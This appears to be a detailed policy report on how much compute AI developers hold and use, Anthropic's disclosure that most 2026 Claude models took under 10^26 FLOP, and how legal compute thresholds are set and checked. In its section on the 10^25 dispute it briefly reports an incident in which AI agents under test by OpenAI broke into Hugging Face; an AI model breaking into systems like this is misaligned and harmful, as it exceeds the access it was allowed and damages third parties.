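OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together come to between 22 and 30%, which agrees with the May estimate. Whether all five labs together had less than half depends partly on how quickly chips start running. But a longer delay would also lower the figures for the labs at Google and Meta, because Epoch AI derives those from the chips their parent companies own. The rest of the world's running compute probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), recommendation systems, image generation, biology and robotics.

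The figures are already out of date. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and the infrastructure around them between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

The estimates also differ in quality. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over time. For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, took about 52% of that power, and that Nvidia and Google chips, at about 977 per megawatt, took the rest. The average is 861 per megawatt, and multiplying it by the model's central value of 1,380 MW gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

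The memo is a rival's guess, and Anthropic's spending suggests it had less compute. By power, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its 2025 cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's. If its fleet were also 42% of OpenAI's, it would have about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the low end of Epoch AI's interval. The power and spending figures could both be right if Anthropic's chips were cheaper or if much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

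The two companies' figures also cover different kinds of chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their own clouds. Epoch AI counts the chips that run Claude there because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, and they are probably missing from its figure. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million. An overseer who cares mainly about training might exclude such chips for both companies, since a developer may be unable to move them to research.

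### Owners, tenants and Colossus 1

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. A registry that recorded only owners would therefore list almost no compute for OpenAI, probably the largest user in the table. It would also overstate Google DeepMind's compute. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but it expects just over half of its AI compute in 2026 to go to its cloud business, whose customers include DeepMind competitors such as Anthropic.

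Chips can also change users without moving. xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, to train its Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the whole site and part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If nothing else had changed since December, renting out Colossus 1 alone would have cut xAI's compute by about half, to 315,000 H100-equivalents, and raised Anthropic's by a quarter, to 1.49 million. The owner, building and grid connection stayed the same, so a registry would have to record tenants to capture the change.

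The work also shifted from training to inference, as Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to ease the usage limits on Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, to explain the switch. The site holds roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a training run that spans all of them, the GB200s would finish each step early and wait for the older chips. Inference doesn't need all the chips to stay synchronized, so the mixture matters much less.

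This explanation is reasonable, but Colossus 1 could still be used for training. Its 150,000 H100s are identical to one another, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about a ninth as many. Tom's Hardware also attributes xAI's 11% utilization to the mixture of chips, although it is unclear which chips that average covers. An overseer should treat the declared use of a site like this as a statement of the tenant's plans, which the tenant could change without altering the hardware.

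(The chip counts add up to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth less than Epoch AI's figure. Even for one of the world's best-known data centres, public estimates don't quite agree.)

### What a developer does with its compute

OpenAI's spending in 2024 can be broken down in the most detail. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. The reports also include $1 billion for research compute, which is one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes that this cost was spread over two years, so it counts $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Together with training, that makes $5 billion for research and development (R&D). These figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year.

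Epoch AI then estimated that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs, meaning the runs that directly produced the models it released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). This was 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending and about 7% of its total compute spending. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

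The 9.6% is rough because most of the $480 million is probably for a single model, GPT-4.5, whose training cost is uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million, while the low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, give similar results. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and both had published enough about their models for Denain and Wu to estimate the cost of the final training runs. Those runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and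 $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes video research.

Final runs take a minority of R&D spending, but data from three companies with wide error bars can't safely support a more specific conclusion. Companies behind the frontier might spend relatively more on final runs because they can copy ideas that the leaders have already tested. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't.

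Final training runs can have a different share of FLOP than of spending. Experiments tend to get less arithmetic from each chip-hour because they crash, sit idle while people read the results, and run on poorly tuned software. If final runs have twice the MFU of other R&D, their 9.6% of the spending buys about 18% of the FLOP. Reinforcement learning reduces this difference, because it is part of a final run and has a low MFU.

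Newer figures separate R&D from serving customers but don't isolate the final runs:

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Serving customers | R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $8.9 billion | Less than a third | Most |

The 2025 split for Anthropic comes from Epoch AI, and the 2026 figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI's share for customers roughly doubled in a year while Anthropic's seems to have fallen, so an analyst shouldn't assume that one company's split holds for another, or for the same company a year later. OpenAI's 2024 figures leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products.

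None of these sources separates compute used for synthetic data from compute used for experiments. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario for AI development, forecast that a leading company would come to spend 20% of its compute on synthetic data and 35% on experiments. These projections can't replace a measurement.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how developers allocate compute, and the company has begun to publish some measurements of its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI R&D in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, and research carried out by AI systems took about 12%. These categories describe the purpose of the work and who did it, so they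 don't show how much compute went to final training runs.

Inference can also be part of R&D. A model runs inference when it writes code for Anthropic's researchers, generates synthetic data or attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. An inspector who finds that most of a site's chips are running inference therefore can't conclude that the site mostly serves customers.

### Anthropic's disclosure

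Developers usually keep their training compute secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that some took far less, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs for training.

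The disclosure was part of an argument about how to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's loss figures and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan attributes the low training compute to quick improvements in algorithms.

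*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Leaving out that later training therefore can't explain low totals.

The statement is still much less informative than a list of models would be. "Most" could mean nine models in ten or just over half, and Anthropic gave no figure for any single model. A company that releases small, medium and large versions could truthfully say "most" even if all its largest models were above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov wrote in a comment on backslashN's post that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10²⁶, and perhaps Opus 5.5 too.

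The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, that appear in Anthropic's charts. The November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally, and its training compute could be above or below 10²⁶. The disclosure does not cover other developers either. McCandlish said that Anthropic has no access to their data and believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Since June, the company has proposed a lower legal threshold, which it expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

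#### How an outside estimate came out too high

Nesov's own earlier estimate shows how an outsider can go wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and after the disclosure he revised two of his assumptions. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token reproduces both results:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
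| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Because Nesov sets the number of tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Making the model 31% smaller cuts the compute by half, and halving the tokens per parameter cuts it by half again.

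Nesov had estimated the model's size partly from the price of using it. A larger model costs more to run, so the price, a guess at the profit margin, and the utilization of the chips that serve customers together give a rough size. He had put utilization at 60 to 70%, but now thinks 40% is closer. At lower utilization each token costs more to produce, so a smaller model can account for the same price. The higher utilization figure had led to an error of about fourfold in his estimate of training compute and to the wrong ratio of tokens to parameters.

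Nesov's revised figures are still guesses, chosen to match the disclosure. He also can't tell whether Anthropic trained with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which would affect how many chips the training needed but not how many FLOP it used.

### A run takes under one percent of a large fleet

Suppose that a developer has one million H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Each has a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a year has 31.5 million seconds. If all the chips train models all year at 40% MFU, they perform

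**1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 40% × 31.5 million s ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP**

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 0.8% of the fleet's annual compute. The whole fleet could complete it in about three days, or 32,000 of the chips could do it in 90 days.

No real fleet works this steadily. If the chips were busy 70% of the time and averaged 20% MFU, they would perform 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the year, and the run would take 2.3% of that. If they were busy 60% of the time and averaged 10% MFU, which most developers would consider poor, the run would still take only about 5%.

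The table combines this section's estimates to trace the world's chips down to one such run. It uses Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 and its R&D share for that year. Anthropic hasn't published its share for final runs, so the table uses OpenAI's from 2024, rounded to 10%.

| Compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20,000,000 |
| Chips in operation, with a one-quarter delay | 16,000,000 |
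| Used by Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Anthropic's R&D | 710,000 |
| Anthropic's final training runs | 71,000 |
| One run of 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over a year at 40% MFU | 7,900 |

One run uses about 1/2,000 of the chips in operation. The compute in the row above it would be enough for nine such runs a year. A company with Anthropic's fleet could therefore release a family of models, each under 10²⁶ FLOP, without having an unusually large amount of compute left over. The disclosure mainly surprised people who expected the largest models to grow with the fleet.

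### From fleet size to model size

The size of a developer's fleet limits how much compute its largest model can use, but that limit is far too high to be useful. In the example above, the fleet could in principle supply 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train one model, more than a hundred times what most of the 2026 Claude models took. Assuming that each of Anthropic's training runs used 10% of a year's compute would have overestimated most of them by at least a factor of ten.

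Growth in a developer's fleet is also an unreliable guide to the compute used in a single training run. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released that year, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. An analyst who extended that trend, or scaled up GPT-4.5's training compute in line with the fleet, would have wrongly expected GPT-5 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

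A large fleet is better evidence of how much research a developer can do and how many customers it can serve. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. To learn how a developer divides its fleet among these uses, an overseer would need records of the work itself, such as the audited logs that Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

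A small fleet is also weak evidence that a developer isn't training a powerful model. The 100,000 H100s that Meta put into one cluster in late 2024 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% MFU. A company with a thirtieth of Anthropic's compute could complete the same run in about three months if it used nearly all of its chips, as a company with few customers to serve might well do.

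## Setting a threshold and applying it

A legal threshold can be based on installed capacity or training compute. Officials can learn the installed capacity before any training starts, but it doesn't show what the chips will be used for. Training compute is closer to what might cause harm, but only the developer can count it directly, so officials depend on the developer's reports.

Hiding 30,000 chips is harder than altering a training log, because the seller, the customs office and the power company all keep their own records. A government that hears about a cluster months before it opens also has time to ask what it is for. A capacity rule doesn't require agreement about MFU or where one training run ends and the next begins. But the rule treats different uses alike. Colossus 1 had the same installed capacity before and after its main use changed from training to inference.

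Heim and Koessler argue for basing the threshold on training compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually ends up with a weaker one. The developer can calculate the figure cheaply and estimate it before training begins. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small companies without a separate rule about size. Heim and Koessler still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and their argument that cutting compute weakens a model holds only for a given model design and training algorithm, both of which have been changing quickly.

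### The rules in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. The United States twice tried to count hardware and dropped both rules in 2025.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Training compute; peak rate of a cluster | 10²⁶ operations per model; 10²⁰ operations per second per cluster | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
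| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | Chips exported to a country; training compute | About 50,000 H100s for most countries; 10²⁶ operations per model | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
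| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute, plus revenue | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025; it takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the security of their parameters and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. A cluster meant machines in a single data centre with fast links between them, so a company that split the same number of chips between two sites might have had nothing to report.

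The Diffusion Framework was a US export rule that capped how many advanced chips most countries could import through 2027. It measured them in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits per number. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, so the cap of 790 million equaled about 50,000 H100s. This unit mostly avoids the problem that a chip's peak rate depends on the number format, though Nvidia's Rubin still scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8. The Commerce Department abandoned the framework two days before companies had to comply.

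The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges that model as capable as those above it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the changes included raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. Changing the 10²⁶ threshold now requires a new law, whereas the European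 Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. The Attorney General can still seek fines. The legislature exempted companies' incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders will learn less from them than the state does.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers based on their spending on compute, and the governor's amendments brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The scope of these laws is not settled in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it implements SB 53.

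### Estimating compute under EU rules

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two ways for a provider to estimate training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak rate and their average utilization. The second counts the operations that the model's design requires, usually with the 6 FLOP rule. Providers may use either method, or another one, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

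A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, so it should make its first estimate before the main training run. The design method suits this early estimate better, because the provider chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance but learns the chips' utilization only once they are running.

The 30% margin is generous enough to cover some of the common mistakes and too tight for others:

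| Mistake | Effect on the estimate | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out attention for Llama 3.1 405B | 6% too low | Yes |
| Applying Llama 3's 41% MFU to all its chip-hours | 19% too high | Yes |
| Using HFU instead of MFU with full recomputation | 33% too high | Borderline |
| Using the chip's sparse peak rate | 100% too high | No |
| Leaving out Beam's reinforcement learning | Probably more than half missing | No |

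Even a good estimate can't show whether a model close to the threshold is above it. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 10.4 × 10²⁴ and still have met the standard. A regulator could reasonably ask to see the calculation behind any figure above about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

Whether a model passes a compute threshold can depend on which training stages count. Beam's main training took 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Its reinforcement learning took another 7 million chip-hours. If the chips averaged 8% of the GB300's 16-bit peak, which is plausible for this kind of work, that stage added about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 7.9 × 10²⁴. At an average of 12%, the total would pass the threshold.

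The AI Act includes such later training. As Heim and Koessler note, its recitals cover all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including fine-tuning and making synthetic data. In 2024 they disagreed with this and wanted to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute, and the largest share they knew of for a big model was 14%. They also noted that downstream companies fine-tune the same model many times, so officials would have to measure it repeatedly. By the estimate above, Beam's reinforcement learning took more compute than its main run, so the argument that later training is too small to matter no longer holds.

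Under the guidelines, a downstream company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Beam's entire main run used. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't specify how a developer should estimate the total.

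### Matching clusters to training runs

The 2023 order used a threshold for clusters and another for models, which makes it possible to work out how well the two fitted together. A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. The time it needs for a run is

**time = training compute ÷ (peak rate × MFU)**

At 40% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes 10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. At 11%, the figure in xAI's leaked memo, it takes 105 days.

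| | 40% MFU | 11% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a 10²⁰ FLOP/s cluster to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 105 days |
| Time for the same cluster to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 11 days |
| H100s needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 117,000 |
| H100s needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 11,700 |

At 40% MFU, 32,000 H100s can produce a model above 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, but their combined peak is only a third of the order's cluster threshold, so officials who relied on cluster reports would have missed the run. At 11% MFU the two thresholds match more closely, because a cluster would have to be slightly above the cluster threshold to finish such a run in 90 days. Cluster reports are therefore more likely to reveal large runs with low utilization than those with high utilization.

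The cluster threshold would have to be about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to include every cluster that could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days at 40% MFU. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, it would be ten times lower, equivalent to 3,200 H100s. A cluster that size needs less than 5 MW of IT power, so there would be far more sites to check, and most would have nothing to do with frontier training. A government that lowers its training threshold therefore can't lower its cluster threshold to match unless it is willing to inspect many ordinary data centres.

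The order set its cluster line at a "theoretical maximum" without naming a number format, and newer chips have made this omission much more serious:

| Number format | H100s that reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Rubins that reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit | 51,000 | 5,700 |
| 4-bit | Not available | 2,900 |

An owner of 10,000 Rubins would be well below the threshold at 16-bit precision and well above it at 8-bit. Any new rule of this kind should specify the number format or, as the export caps did, use a unit that accounts for it.

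On LessWrong, backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if a few thousand chips are enough. On this evidence it hasn't failed yet, because finding a new algorithm takes many experiments in addition to the final run, and Anthropic did its experiments on a very large fleet, but copying a published algorithm would take much less compute.

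### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 and its threshold of 10²⁶, which it called a starting point. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the transparency laws, export controls and data collection safety advocates had so far pursued were "not enough". The company began to propose a threshold of 10²⁵ that month. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would periodically assess developers and their frontier models, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if they found an imminent risk of certain disasters. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than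 $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected within days. "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" he asked in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30, he argued that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said that rich companies could easily absorb the cost of compliance and that smaller ones would fall further behind.

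Anthropic replied mainly by disclosing in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss highly capable models. He said that relying on it had already left one incident outside regulation, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This example is hard to check because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the models involved.

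Sacks's and Anthropic's figures differ by a factor of ten or more, but both could be right. Sacks is describing the largest models from any developer, while Anthropic is describing most of its own releases. His figure of 10²⁷ is presumably an outside estimate, whereas Anthropic would know how much compute its own models took. Sacks also defines the frontier by training compute, while Anthropic defines it by capability. If some of the most capable models in the world took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Anthropic says, then the size of the largest run is a poor reason to keep the threshold high.

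Rental prices help in assessing Sacks's separate worry about smaller firms. Nvidia's B200, which has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, rented for $6.01 an hour in October.

| Training compute | Rent at 40% MFU | Rent at 10% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $19 million | $74 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $185 million | $740 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.9 billion | $7.4 billion |

Few startups spend $19 million on one training run, and most spend far less. Those that do probably spend several times as much on compute overall, since final runs usually take a minority of R&D compute spending. But a well-funded startup could cross 10²⁵ and still be far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, and for such a company the cost of audits would matter. It would matter more under the plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which adds embedded evaluators with employee-level access and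 speed limits on AI that improves itself.

Two drafting details could matter more to startups than the threshold. The first is whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's open model must count that model's training compute as its own. If so, a startup could cross 10²⁵ by spending a few thousand dollars on computing, and Sacks would be right about Silicon Valley. The Commission's one-third rule prevents this in Europe. The second is whether the law exempts small companies. IT之家 describes Anthropic's proposal as a threshold for models from large developers, which suggests that it does, but 24/7 Wall St. describes a draft that treats any model above 10²⁵ as a frontier system. A revenue minimum like California's would remove most of Sacks's objection.

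Safety advocates also objected to the draft because, they said, it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Politico said the draft would override some state laws, but by late November Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on this with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If states can go further, their own thresholds will still matter alongside a federal one.

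Another proposal in Congress is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. A new version released in November adds AI that improves itself to the catastrophic risks the act covers, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). California may move away from compute for some purposes. In November the state recommended baseline standards that every AI company would have to follow and a power to cap the use of AI to develop its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The training compute of any one model would be a poor measure of that use, because developing successors consists largely of experiments and inference.

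### How many models a threshold would cover

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should be only a first filter. Officials would use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do would then determine what the developer has to change. Some false alarms are acceptable if they lead only to light duties, such as a notification and a round of testing. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem, because nobody examines models below the threshold. This favours 10²⁵ over 10²⁶ if crossing the threshold triggers light duties. The choice is harder if crossing it triggers the heavier duties in Amodei's plan.

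The number of models also matters, because each one takes up officials' time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast it to the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The median forecast averages about 37 new models a year above 10²⁵ and 21 above 10²⁶, with more in the later years. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore less than double the caseload. An office could handle three or four notifications a month, especially since a few companies would send most of them, but it would need many more staff if it had to approve each model before release.

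The forecast starts from the world's total AI computation, which Kumar and Manning assume will grow 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 6.3-fold from past training runs and 3.4-fold from a separate forecast, with the second given three times the weight of the first. They assign 40% of the computation to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Then they divide the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

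The 40% now looks much too high compared with the roughly 7% of compute spending that went to OpenAI's final runs in 2024. Anthropic's disclosure suggests the same for the 10²⁶ threshold. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning used a database that includes only notable models, so their counts leave out many less notable ones, and they don't count companies that modify existing models. They also warn that some of the models they count will never be subject to EU or US law, such as those Chinese companies release only in China. The forecast is more useful for comparing thresholds than for deciding how many people to hire.

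They also tested a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The median forecast would then stay at 14 to 16 covered models a year until 2028. A steady caseload is attractive for a regulator, but developers keep the size of their runs secret, so a company couldn't tell whether its own model was covered. One developer's inefficient run could also exempt its competitors' models. If the largest run has reached 10²⁷ FLOP, as Sacks says, the threshold would now be 10²⁶ and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it.

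Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem, because the same amount of compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP two years ago would now take 1.1 × 10²⁵, and a regulator would have to cut the threshold to about a ninth of its original level to keep covering it. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold, for example if tests show that models just above it pose little risk, or if cheaper compute brings many small developers above it.

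Better measures of ability are harder to obtain at the right time. Tests of a model's skills need a finished or partly trained model. "Effective compute" adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms, but someone has to measure how much better they are. Pachocki proposed limits on pretraining loss, with developers crossing each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be, but loss doesn't change with reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what they can do in science and programming. A legal limit on loss alone would let developers put unlimited compute into reinforcement learning.

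### Thresholds for the whole developer

A law can also apply to companies instead of models. SB 53 partly does this with its $500 million revenue threshold, which is easy to check against audited accounts. But revenue is a weak guide to risk. A laboratory with nothing to sell yet could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP while staying below the threshold. It would still have some duties under SB 53, but not the heavier ones.

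Spending on compute is a better measure. The RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training frontier models. The amount of compute that corresponds to such a threshold changes with market prices. Because B200 rents rose during 2026, $100 million bought 29% less compute in October than in January. At October's price and 40% MFU, it bought about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies that own their chips, like Google, don't pay rent, so the law would have to specify how to price their hardware.

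Counting the compute itself avoids the question of price. At 20% MFU and a busy share of 70%, one H100 performs about 4.4 × 10²¹ useful FLOP in a year. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a year for all of a developer's research and training would apply to companies that use at least about 23,000 H100s for that work. Renting that much capacity costs around $530 million a year. Anthropic's R&D used roughly 30 times that capacity at the end of 2025, so the company would be covered even if every Claude model stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. A startup that spent $19 million on a single training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would not be covered.

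A company-wide threshold gives developers a reason to describe research as something else, such as inference for customers. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would help a regulator check these descriptions, because they record the chip-hours, type of chip, user and purpose of each job. Chip-hours are more useful than FLOP here because nobody needs to know the MFU to count them. Under a training threshold set in FLOP, a developer with 11% MFU can use 3.6 times as many chip-hours as one with 40% before the law applies. Counting chip-hours instead would treat the two developers the same. This is fairer if the aim is to limit the resources a company devotes to research, but less fair if the aim is to find the most capable models.

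## Checking a developer's figure for a training run

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 50,000 H100s over 60 days, using 16-bit numbers. The figure is just below California's threshold of 10²⁶, so an official has good reason to check it. The developer could have made a mistake, or left out some training to avoid the law's duties. If it has to explain what its chips were doing, it could also have overstated the figure to hide a secret run.

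The official can compare the figure with the model's size and training data, the chip-hours on the cloud provider's bill, the electricity used, and copies of the model saved during training. A false figure may easily match one of these records, but matching all four is harder.

### One run in four records

The entries below are invented.

| Record | Who holds it | Entry | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
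| Model and data | Developer | 400 billion parameters used per token; 33 trillion tokens | 6 × N × D = 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | Cloud provider | 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours | At most 2.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Electricity | Data centre | 90 GWh used by the IT equipment | 62.5 MW on average, enough for 43,000 H100s at full load |
| Saved training records | Developer | Checkpoints that divide the run into 1,000 segments | The official can re-run some segments and compare the results |

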